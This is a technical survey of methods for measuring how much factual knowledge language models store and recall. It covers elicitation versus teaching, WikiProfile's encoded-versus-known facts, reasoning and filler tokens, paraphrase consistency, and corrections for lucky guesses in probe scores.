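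EDL per example can rise during teaching when a task has many parts. If a task has *K* equally common parts and the model has to see each one at least once, the first examples help with only a few test questions. In a mathematical model of this case, EDL per example peaks at about 1.8*K* examples and then falls. In one experiment, teaching models multiplication first reduced the information needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100.

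### Whether a class prior would pass for elicitation

By these three measures, a learned class prior looks like elicitation. Suppose a program with no language model starts by giving seven continents equal probability. After each training fact, it updates its probabilities from the counts so far, adding one to each count. Suppose also that 72% of the answers are Antarctica and the rest are split evenly among the other six continents.

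On average, the program's EDL per example rises slightly over the first three examples, to 0.39 bits, and then falls to about 0.02 bits by 800 examples. At that point its total EDL is about 16 bits, and its accuracy has risen from 14% to 72%. Spread over OptiPrompt's 3,840 numbers, 16 bits is 0.004 bits per number, which is below the range for elicitation even though the program never stored anything about geography.

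Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL measures how much predictions improve but not how, so the improvement could come from statistical regularities. They report that EDL falls to nearly zero when they randomly shuffle the answers as a control. On a lopsided relation it would not fall that far, because shuffling preserves the class prior, and the counting program would reach the same 16 bits. Subtracting the shuffled result from the real one should therefore remove most of the class prior's contribution, but not the contribution of name cues.

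Counting trained parameters has the same problem. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how few parameters need training to bring out a capability. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered fits a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The paper suggests that this relationship may offer a way to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

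For a lopsided relation, changing one parameter could be enough to teach a model most of what fine-tuning would. For each token in its vocabulary, BERT has a number that it adds to the token's score at every blank. Raising the number for "Antarctica" far enough would take accuracy on "continent" from 25.4% with the hand-written template to 72.3%. Fine-tuning all of BERT's weights, as BERTriple did, reached 80.4%, so changing that one number would achieve 85% of that gain, entirely by teaching. Randomly chosen parameters would rarely include that number, but the example shows that a small update can be enough for teaching as well as for elicitation.

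Donoway and colleagues describe experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, using models with 1 to 14 billion weights. *Bits That Count*, which also uses EDL, adds reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. Science questions come closest to factual recall, but many share general principles, so learning one answer can help with others, whereas learning one person's birthplace doesn't help with another's. These results are good evidence that EDL can separate elicitation from teaching for skills, but they don't settle whether it can do so for facts.

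Planted facts would allow a direct test of whether EDL can identify elicitation in a factual probe. A tester could repeat Allen-Zhu and Li's fine-tuning on half of their invented people and measure EDL on the other half, where nearly all of the improvement in predicting birthplaces would have to come from elicitation. The tester could then repeat the fine-tuning with people the model had never encountered, most of them born in the same city. Any improvement in this case would have to come from teaching. If EDL followed the same pattern in both cases, it could not identify elicitation.

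## Measuring recall in current large models

Most recent studies of large models do no training, so there are no training facts to teach the model the answers. They ask about the same fact in several ways. But the text around a question can still supply information, and Calderon and colleagues put a passage of roughly a hundred words before some of their questions.

### Encoded facts and known facts

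Calderon and colleagues wanted to distinguish facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of models such as GPT-5, so the researchers defined storage and recall in terms of the answers a model gives.

The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact comes from the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed with bassist Bobby Paterson. The passage given to the model ends at "along with bassist", just before his name. In one test, the model continues the passage. In another, the passage is followed by a question about the bassist, because a chat model might continue the text sensibly without naming him.

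The other eight questions come without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday language. Two reverse the question and ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these four.

Each model answers every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers. A question's score is the share of right answers among those that are clearly right or wrong:

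$$g(q) = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}$$

A model *encodes* a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tests, *E*. It *knows* the fact if it scores above 0.5 on all four open questions, *Q*:

$$\text{encodes: } \max_{q \in E} g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows: } \min_{q \in Q} g(q) > 0.5$$

The models take the passage tests without reasoning first, so that they can't work out the answer in writing. They answer the other questions both with and without reasoning. For six of the 13 models, the results were:

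| Model | Encoded (%) | Encoded and known without reasoning (%) | Encoded, known only with reasoning (%) | Encoded, not known either way (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

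Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts even though it encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Obscure facts were harder to recall but only slightly less likely to be encoded. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of those from the most-visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least-visited pages.

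The 95–98% figure applies to facts that large models have probably seen in training. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because pretraining data almost always includes it, and they caution that other sources may give different results.

### How the definitions widen the gap

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one test out of two, but as knowing it only if it passes four out of four. This difference alone would create a gap between the facts encoded and the facts known. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, with or without a passage, and the results were independent. It would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and know 66% (0.9⁴). In practice, a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others, which makes this effect smaller.

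The direct questions are more closely comparable to the passage tests because they have the same answers. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded. By this measure it failed to recall about 17% of them, compared with about 35% when the reversed questions also count.

GPT-5 scored 74% on the reversed questions, which ask for the band. The passage already includes the band's name, so the passage tests never require the model to produce it. A model could therefore have stored the link from the band to the bassist but not the reverse link. Calderon and colleagues argue that models do store both directions, because in multiple-choice form the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, and were easier for nine of the 13 models.

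However, the wrong options may have been easier to eliminate in the reversed questions. In the published example, the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question mentions Friends Again as the members' former band, so a model can rule that option out even if it has stored nothing about Paterson.

Wording mattered much less than it had for BERT. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference across 104 comparisons between formal and everyday phrasings. They compared overall success rates, though, so a model could miss different facts with each wording without changing the result.

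### Could the passage give the answer away?

Cao and colleagues found that passages helped BERT partly by implying the answer. If WikiProfile's passages do the same, a model can be scored as encoding a fact it never stored. When it then fails the questions without the passage, the missing fact looks like a failure of recall.

Nothing in the Love and Money passage suggests the name Bobby Paterson. No passage contains its answer, but some do suggest it, and Calderon and colleagues used a series of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove these. The first prompt instructs the model to avoid easy completions such as "South Africa" after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". Three more prompts check whether the passage has a single correct completion and whether someone could guess it. Together, these three kept 12,031 of 33,709 candidates. A later check of the direct and reversed questions removed 31.5%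 of the remaining facts because they were guessable, likely to change over time or badly paired.

The prompt that checks for guessing includes an example of a passage that should pass. In the passage, the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens was largely abandoned after the rise of Christianity, then refurbished, and it hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the "first modern Olympics", which is the answer. According to the prompt, the location hints at the Olympics, but the full answer counts as specific knowledge. Yet a model that had stored only that the first modern Olympics took place in Athens could complete the passage without knowing anything about the stadium.

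Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a questionable judge of difficulty because it is one of the models under test and, by the study's measure, encodes 97.5% of the facts. A model that has stored an answer may misjudge how easily another model could guess it.

The paper's appendices vary the pass mark, the grader and the number of answers per question, but they don't measure how often a model could complete the passage without knowing the fact. The manual check covered 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and led to the removal of 43. It finds faulty questions, but it doesn't measure how often a model could answer without knowing the fact either.

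A simple calculation shows how much guessing could matter. Let *s* be the share of facts a model has stored and *c* the share of the other passages that it can complete anyway. If it completes every passage whose fact it has stored, the share it appears to encode, *A*, is:

$$A = s + (1 - s)\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{A - c}{1 - c}$$

If *c* were 30%, GPT-5's share would fall from 95.3% to 93.3%, so guesses would explain at most 2 points of its 34-point recall shortfall. Gemma 3 27B's share would fall from 76.4% to 66.3%, and guesses could explain 10 points of its 40-point shortfall. Guessing from the passage therefore doesn't seriously threaten the main result for the strongest models, but it could distort comparisons with weaker ones.

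The value of *c* is unknown. For Gemma 3 1B it cannot exceed 14.3%, because that is the share of all facts the model appears to encode. Larger models are better at inference and may guess more. A tester could measure *c* with passages from documents published after a model's training, as Lee and colleagues did with OLMo 2 for other questions.

### What reasoning adds

Calderon and colleagues report that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but could not recall directly. For facts the models had not encoded, the paper gives the recovery rate as 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another, and its detailed results work out to about 4–19%.

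For the strongest models, the share of unencoded facts that reasoning recovers is based on very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode about 40 facts, and reasoning recovered about six of them. GPT-5 mini gives a more reliable comparison because it failed to encode about 360. Reasoning recovered 19% of those, compared with 52% of the facts the model had encoded but could not recall.

Luck can't fully explain the gains from reasoning in most of the models trained to reason, because reasoning also made their right answers more consistent. If reasoning only made answers more varied, a model would more often get at least one of its eight answers right but less often get nearly all of them right. This happened with Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion weights, which reasoned only because they were prompted to.

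A model might also work out the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely, because their questions don't require several steps. They acknowledge that the difference between encoded and other facts doesn't rule this out, since a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to work it out.

*Thinking to Recall* tested what it is about reasoning that helps. It replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler contains no information about any fact, so it cannot teach the model an answer or give it a cue. Accuracy still rose:

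| Questions | No reasoning (%) | Filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified, 1,000 difficult factual questions | 20.6 | 26.2 |
| EntityQuestions, 1,000 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers | 45.7 | 55.4 |

With its own reasoning, the model scored about 28% and 57% on slightly smaller sets of the same questions. Repeating the sentence helped more than writing it once, which suggests that the model uses the extra tokens for computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, performance declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

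Filler also fell short of real reasoning when the model had up to 100 attempts per question. To find out what the content of the reasoning adds, the paper extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning. It removed any that restated the question or gave the answer, then put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length.

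When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model answered Jitari Malla. With filler, it named the seventh king. Given its own list of the first nine kings, it correctly answered Birendra. The list may have helped it recall a stored fact. But the list also rules out nine candidates, so a model that had stored only that Birendra was a king of Nepal might have reached the answer by elimination. It would have inferred the answer rather than been taught it, but it would still get credit for having stored it.

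Some of the extracted facts still mentioned the right answer without linking it to the question, and those mentions could serve as cues. A stricter version of the experiment excluded every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank, but the model still did considerably better than with filler, so related facts help even when they don't include the answer.

Errors in the reasoning also carry over to the final answer. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of this difference may come from harder questions, which produce more errors at both stages. Among attempts at the same question, those with a false fact still tended to do worse.

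Ma and Hewitt tested four models trained to reason on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that the models' default reasoning was not their best for recalling facts. Because this instruction contains no facts, it can elicit more knowledge without teaching any. With better reasoning, GPT-5 may also be able to recall some of the 12.2% of facts that it encoded but did not recall even with reasoning.

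### What a classifier can learn from its labels

Teaching is a more direct concern when the tester trains a classifier on a model's internal vectors. In their study of hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues trained one on right and wrong answers to 2,000 questions. It outperformed the best untrained method, which showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct and used the probability of "correct" as the score. Since the untrained method had no labelled examples, some of the classifier's lead could come from what it learned from the labels.

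Gekhman and colleagues trained their classifier on a right and a wrong answer to each question. They used questions where the model's own answer exactly matched the one in Wikidata, then sampled more answers with more randomness and picked a wrong one. Other studies label whatever answers a model gives, so the right answers mostly come from questions about facts the model has learned, and the wrong ones from questions about facts it hasn't. A classifier trained on those answers might detect whether the model has learned about a topic rather than which answer is right. Taking both answers from the same question avoids this problem, though Gekhman and colleagues did not test how much difference it made.

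Every answer labeled right in training was also the model's default answer, so the classifier could have learned another shortcut, which is to recognize answers to which the model assigns high probability. This shortcut can't explain the classifier's lead, however, since ranking answers by output probability worked less well.

The form of the names is more of a problem. In training, every right answer matched Wikidata's form exactly, but the wrong answers did not have to match any Wikidata name. For 64% of the test questions, the model's own answers did not include the recorded one, so Gekhman and colleagues added it by hand. A classifier that had learned to score Wikidata-style names higher could have picked out the added answer without any information about the fact. For the Volvo B58, the classifier scored "Volvo Buses", the recorded answer, at 0.465 and "Volvo" at 0.080, although both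 counted as correct. Favoring either Wikidata's form or the more precise answer would produce this difference.

The study's most striking result, which depends on these added answers, is that for 9% of the questions the classifier ranked the recorded answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. Letting the classifier choose among the model's own answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and always including the recorded answer among the choices raised it to 32.0%.

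A tester could check for this shortcut by adding wrong answers that are also in Wikidata's form, such as the recorded manufacturers of other products. If the classifier still ranked the right manufacturer first, the form of the name could not explain the ranking.

Answers that appeared in both training and test are another possible source of teaching, since the study's filters did not remove them. If one record label was the right answer to many of the 500 training questions about labels, the classifier could have learned to favor it. This is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because the classifier also did better on marriages, where few people are the right answer to more than one question. Names could still provide cues there, since spouses often share a surname or a language.

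To measure what the labels taught, a tester needs to keep the labels and remove the stored facts. One control would train a classifier on the same labels but give it only the text of each question and answer. Another would use the vectors of a model that had learned language without reading the test facts. If either control ranked the right answer higher in more than half of the pairs, the excess would show how much a classifier can achieve without the stored facts. Hewitt and Liang's control, which randomizes the labels, would not work here because it would remove the class prior and the name cues as well, so the classifier would fall to chance however much the real labels had taught it. Gekhman and colleagues compared their classifier only with scores based on the model's output probabilities.

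*Thinking to Recall* offers some independent support for hidden knowledge. It tested the same four EntityQuestions relations, and with reasoning its models gave correct answers that they had rarely or never given without it. It trained no classifier, so those answers could not have come from a classifier's training labels. But it tested different models and measured accuracy instead of rankings, so it can't show how much of the earlier classifier's lead came from stored facts.

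## Whether a probe score is a lower bound or an overestimate

A poorly worded query can miss facts a model has stored, which lowers its score on a factual probe. Guessing and teaching raise the score by producing right answers for facts the model has not stored. Since 2019, researchers have often read the score as a lower bound, taking a model that gets 31% of the facts right to have stored at least 31% of them. The score is instead an overestimate if guessing and teaching add more right answers than the query misses.

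### The lower-bound argument

Petroni and colleagues used a single hand-written template per relation. They argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the model knows, because for some relations they had found other templates that worked better and others that worked worse. They compared the model to a database that stores a relation under the name "works-For". A user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing back, even if the database holds every fact.

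Jiang and colleagues used the same argument to justify looking for better prompts. In one example, BERT completes "DirectX is developed by" with Intel and ranks the right answer, Microsoft, second. With "DirectX is created by", it ranks Microsoft first. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) repeats that a LAMA score can only be a lower bound, because a relation can usually be worded in more than one way.

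Step by step, the argument is:

1. A model can store a fact that a particular query fails to elicit.
2. If a model answers correctly, it has stored the fact.
3. The share of right answers therefore can't exceed the share of facts stored, whatever the query.
4. The query with the highest score therefore gives the tightest bound.

A probe score can be too low because queries can miss stored facts. It can also be too high, because a right answer doesn't always show that the model stored the fact. For example, AutoPrompt's query for offices held made BERT answer "bishop" for everyone, so its answers for actual bishops were correct but weren't evidence that it had stored those facts.

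Suppose a tester writes seven prompts that ask for a place's continent, and each prompt makes the model name a different continent regardless of the place. For any place, one of the seven answers is right. If every right answer showed that the model had stored the fact, we would conclude that it had stored the continent of every place on Earth, even though none of its answers depended on the place.

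The DirectX example is also ambiguous. BERT gave Microsoft a probability of about 11% with both wordings. The second wording put Microsoft first only because Intel fell from about 35% to 10%. BERT may have stored the fact, or it may have been choosing among well-known technology companies.

A language model always ranks some token first, whereas a database that lacks a fact returns nothing, so the comparison with a database fails. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) lists the ability to return no answer among the properties of knowledge bases that these models lack. Petroni and colleagues' definition of knowing a fact counts any right answer as knowledge, including lucky guesses.

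### Missed facts and false credit

Let *K* be the share of test facts the model has stored, *e* the share of those that the query elicits, and *g* the share of the other facts that the model gets right anyway. Then:

$$\text{score} = K e + (1 - K)\, g$$

The second term is false credit, the right answers on facts the model has not stored. Suppose a model has stored 30% of the facts and a tester tries two queries, each of which elicits 80% of them:

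| | *K* (%) | *e* (%) | *g* (%) | Recalled (%) | False credit (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 30 | 80 | 25 | 24.0 | 17.5 | 41.5 |
| Query B | 30 | 80 | 5 | 24.0 | 3.5 | 27.5 |

Query A's score overestimates how much the model has stored by 11.5 points, and query B's score underestimates it by 2.5. Both queries elicit the same number of facts, but someone who saw only the scores would conclude that query A had uncovered another 14% of the facts.

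The score is a lower bound when it is no greater than *K*. Putting the formula into that condition and rearranging gives:

$$(1 - K)\, g \le K (1 - e) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g \le \frac{K(1-e)}{1-K}$$

In words, the false credit must not exceed the stored facts that the query misses. For the model in the example, the limit on *g* is 0.06/0.7, or 8.6%. It drops to 7.9% if the model also guesses at the stored facts that the query misses.

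The limit on *g* gets stricter as the query gets better. If a query elicits 95% of the stored facts instead of 80%, *g* can be at most 2.1%. If it elicits all of them, a single lucky guess makes the score too high. The best query's score is therefore the most likely to be an overestimate, unless the tester has also removed the guesses.

The limit also depends on the relation. Suppose a prompt leads the model to answer "Antarctica" whenever it has no stored answer, and this guess is right 72% of the time (*g* = 72%). A query that elicits 80% of the stored facts then gives a lower bound only if the model has stored at least 78% of them. For birthplaces, where no city dominates, *g* might be 2%, and the model would need to have stored only 9%.

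Guesses can add little to a model's score when it has stored nearly all the facts being tested. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 encoded about 95% of their facts but, without reasoning, failed to recall about a third of those. Correct guesses on the facts it hadn't encoded could add at most about 5 points, much less than the roughly 30 points lost to failed recall. So a plain query to a strong current model probably gives a lower bound on its knowledge of well-known facts. The risk of an overestimate is greater for small models and obscure facts.

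### Right answers without recall

A hand-written query isn't trained on any facts, but *g* can still be well above zero. Saynova and colleagues developed PRISM, a method for collecting clear examples of recall, heuristics and guesswork.

PRISM counts an answer as guesswork if it is among the model's top three for only one wording of the query, and as confident if it is among the top three for at least five. It checks confident answers for three shortcuts: the answer overlaps with the subject's name, the model associates the name with the place given as the answer, or the model gives the same answer when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject. Its examples of heuristics are confident answers about invented subjects that fit exactly one of these shortcuts.

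An answer counts as exact recall only if it is correct and confident, no shortcut was found, and the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 1,000 views in 2019. Page views are a rough guide to whether the model has learned about the subject. For example, GPT-2 XL answered that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore for seven wordings of the prompt, and Ong's page had 1,418 views.

Across seven relations, 191 facts passed these tests for GPT-2 XL and 580 for Llama 2 7B. These numbers don't give the share of right answers that come from recall, because PRISM leaves out unclear cases. The closest thing to such a breakdown comes from the 1,209 right answers by GPT-2 XL that Saynova and colleagues checked for shortcuts, which are from a dataset called CounterFact:

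| Right answers in CounterFact | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut could have produced the answer | 510 | 42 |
| No shortcut found, more than 1,000 page views | 478 | 40 |
| No shortcut found, fewer page views | 193 | 16 |
| No shortcut found, no page-view figure | 28 | 2 |

If the model recalled only the 478, the other 60% of its right answers would be wrongly counted as knowledge. That share is probably too high, because the shortcut filters are broad. For example, they flag "MacApp, a product created by Apple" because the model also predicts Apple when "it" replaces "MacApp". A model that had stored this fact would fail the check too.

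Another test by Saynova and colleagues gave a much smaller number. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. The probability rose for 22 of the 1,209 answers and fell by less than 40% for another 37. These 59 answers, about 5%, barely depended on the subject. Some of the queries made the answer easy to guess without the subject, such as one saying that a person's expertise "is in the field of quantum", which the model completed with "physics". But noise also destroys name cues, so this test can't detect answers that rely on them.

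The true share of false credit could lie almost anywhere between these two figures. Even the 478 may include guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording per fact and PRISM needs several to identify guesswork. The filters also miss some shortcuts. They failed to catch 1,771 confident answers that GPT-2 XL gave about invented subjects. For example, the model assigned the invented Nina Schopenhauer to philosophy, perhaps because of Arthur Schopenhauer.

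None of these counts gives *g*, because a tester also needs to know how many unstored facts the model got wrong, and the 1,209 include only right answers. Matched names could help estimate part of *g* for current models. To study how models label texts, *When the Text Is Silent* pairs each of 995 public figures with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differs by a single edit, and an unrelated invented name for the same region and gender. In a factual probe, a tester could ask the same question about the real name and the controls, and count how often a control name alone produces the real person's answer.

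### Answers that change with the wording

Paraphrase tests provide evidence about *e*, because a model that recalls a fact with one wording and misses it with another has stored something that a single query can fail to elicit. Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a set of 328 wordings for 38 relations, which experts checked by hand. They tested 31 relations in which each subject has one right answer, and let the models choose only among the relation's possible answers. For a fact with *n* wordings, they measured:

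$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{pairs of wordings that get the same answer}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The averages over relations were:

| | Right with LAMA's wording (%) | Consistency (%) | Right with every wording (%) | Right with at least one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 | 63.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 | 60.1 |
| Most common answer | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 | 23.2 |

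BERT-large correctly named Amsterdam as the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw when the prompt used "was born in", but it answered Madagascar when the prompt used "is native to" and Luxembourg when it used "is a … -born person".

BERT-large's score of 48.1% with LAMA's wording could be a lower bound or an overestimate of what it has stored. The model may have stored all 65.7% of the facts that some wording brings out, and never guessed correctly. LAMA's wording would then elicit 73% of the stored facts, and the score would be a lower bound. Or the model may have stored only the 29.5% of facts that it gets right every time, and correctly guessed 26% of the others with LAMA's wording. The score would then be almost 19 points too high. That guess rate is plausible, since giving the most common answer every time scores 23.1%.

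Consistency across rewordings doesn't show whether a probe score is a lower bound or an overestimate, because a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. BERT-large wrongly answered "Microsoft" to three differently worded questions about who made Yahoo! Messenger. A small RoBERTa model trained on 1 million tokens was more consistent than a larger one trained on 100 million (37.1% against 31.5%), but only half as accurate.

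Elazar and colleagues also trained BERT-base to give the same answer to different wordings, using three relations. On 25 other relations, the share of facts it got right with every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. This looks like better elicitation, since the training included no facts from the tested relations. When they left out the part that also trained it to give the right answer, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%, because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer to different wordings.

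Newer models still change their answers when a question is reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1, on factual and mathematical questions. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the 13, wrote the paraphrases. People checked about 1,250 of them and judged that 92–98% had exactly the same meaning as the originals. Rewording usually changed overall accuracy by less than 5 points, but the grade changed for up to 23% of the questions. Average accuracy can therefore stay steady even as the set of questions a model gets right changes.

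Not all of these changes involve a right answer. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 answered 9.1% of the questions correctly in their original wording and 6.8% by majority vote across the wordings, while the grade changed for 21.8%. Even if no question was right both times, at most 15.9% of questions could have changed to or from a right answer. For at least the other 5.9%, the model switched between a wrong answer and declining to answer.

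Faghih and colleagues treat the share of questions that a model gets right with at least one wording as an approximate upper bound on its latent knowledge. This share can underestimate that knowledge, because every wording might miss a stored fact, or overestimate it, because more wordings give the model more chances to guess, so it isn't a strict bound in either direction. One right answer is fairly good evidence of storage on SimpleQA, where lucky guesses are rare, but weak evidence on a question with seven possible answers.

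*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that 15–30% of benchmark questions got more than one distinct answer across paraphrases, and that the more consistent models often had low accuracy. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that cause errors. Even in larger models, many right answers became wrong with at least one of several paraphrases. Because these paraphrases were written to cause errors, the results describe the worst case rather than how often ordinary rewording causes a wrong answer.

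### A corrected bound, a profile or a causal account

One response is to keep the lower bound but subtract the false credit. Since *e* can't be more than 1, the score can't be more than *K* + (1 − *K*)*g*, which gives:

$$K \ge \frac{\text{score} - g}{1 - g}$$

For queries A and B, the corrected bounds are 22.0% and 23.7%, both below the true 30%. For OptiPrompt's score of 48.6% on BERT-base, the bound is about 38% if *g* is 17.3%, the score from guessing the most common training answers. It is about 31% if *g* is 25.8%, the score from fine-tuning a network with random embeddings. These figures are rough because *g* varies by relation, and the correction should be applied to each relation separately.

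With the correction, people can still compare models using a single number. But it works only if the tester doesn't underestimate *g*, which could happen if a random network is much harder to teach than a pretrained one. The corrected figure can also be far too low. Zhao and colleagues, who built the BELIEF-ICL benchmark, warn that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate recall in models that predict the next token.

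Other researchers prefer several results to a single score. Calderon and colleagues classify each fact by whether a model encodes it and whether it can recall it. Faghih and colleagues report average accuracy across wordings, along with the share of facts a model gets right in at least one wording and in every wording. Zhong and colleagues also saw value in comparing specific predictions across several prompts. For Dante, the results might show that a model answers "Florence" in nine wordings out of ten, ranks it above other Italian cities, and doesn't give it when "he" replaces his name. Together, these are much better evidence of a stored fact than one right answer.

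Profiles take many more queries, and their cutoffs are partly arbitrary. Saynova and colleagues chose theirs by inspecting examples. Profiles can also leave the ranking of two models unclear if one recalls more facts reliably and the other recalls more facts with at least one wording. Because a profile still consists of answers, an unusually good guess can look like recall.

Zhong and colleagues proposed tracing predictions back to individual training examples, which could show whether the model learned a fact in pretraining or from the probe. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) addresses part of this problem by causally linking a model's predictions to properties of its training data.

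Saynova and colleagues instead scrambled the subject's vectors inside the network, restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the answer's original probability came back. A small classifier trained on these measurements could distinguish exact recall, heuristics, guesswork and ordinary text completion with 72–78% accuracy, where chance is 25%, which is good evidence that the model processes them differently. But the classifier would still mislabel about a quarter of the answers, and they had trained it on examples that PRISM had selected for being clear.

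Tracing an answer to its source in the training data may also be difficult, because there may be no single source passage. OLMo 2 still learned many facts after researchers had replaced every document that named both the subject and the object. Outsiders can't attempt either kind of tracing for models without public weights or training data.

The choice depends largely on how easy the answers are to guess. For a seven-digit medical code, *g* is close to zero and a plain score is already a lower bound. For names and dates with many possible answers, a measured correction is probably enough. For continents or sports positions, a small error in *g* can change the result completely, so a single score is weak evidence about storage, even after correction.

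Each control estimates only part of *g*, and each can miss something:

| Source of false credit | Control | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Common answers in the probe training facts | Always give the most common training answer | Shows what a prompt could have learned, not what it did learn |
| Other patterns that tuning picks up | Random-model control, or a score on "hard" facts only | A pretrained network may be easier to teach, and some hard facts can still be guessed |
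| A prompt's preference for certain answers | Hide the subject, or use evenly spread answers as in WIKI-UNI | Stored facts also create preferences, and the new test facts may be more obscure |
| Name cues from pretraining | Remove facts with helpful names, or ask about matched invented names | Removal also discards stored facts, and an invented name may resemble a famous one |
| Type cues | Score only candidates of the right type, with and without the cue | A shorter list of candidates makes guessing easier |
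| Answer leakage from examples or passages | Remove or mask the answer | The remaining text may still imply it |
| Answers shared between training and test facts | Use different answers in each | Training may suppress the test answers and hide stored facts |
| Any useful information in the training facts | Give the same training to a matching model that never saw the test facts | Few large models have such a match |
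| Lucky guesses | Require the right answer in several wordings | A constant answer passes whenever it is right |
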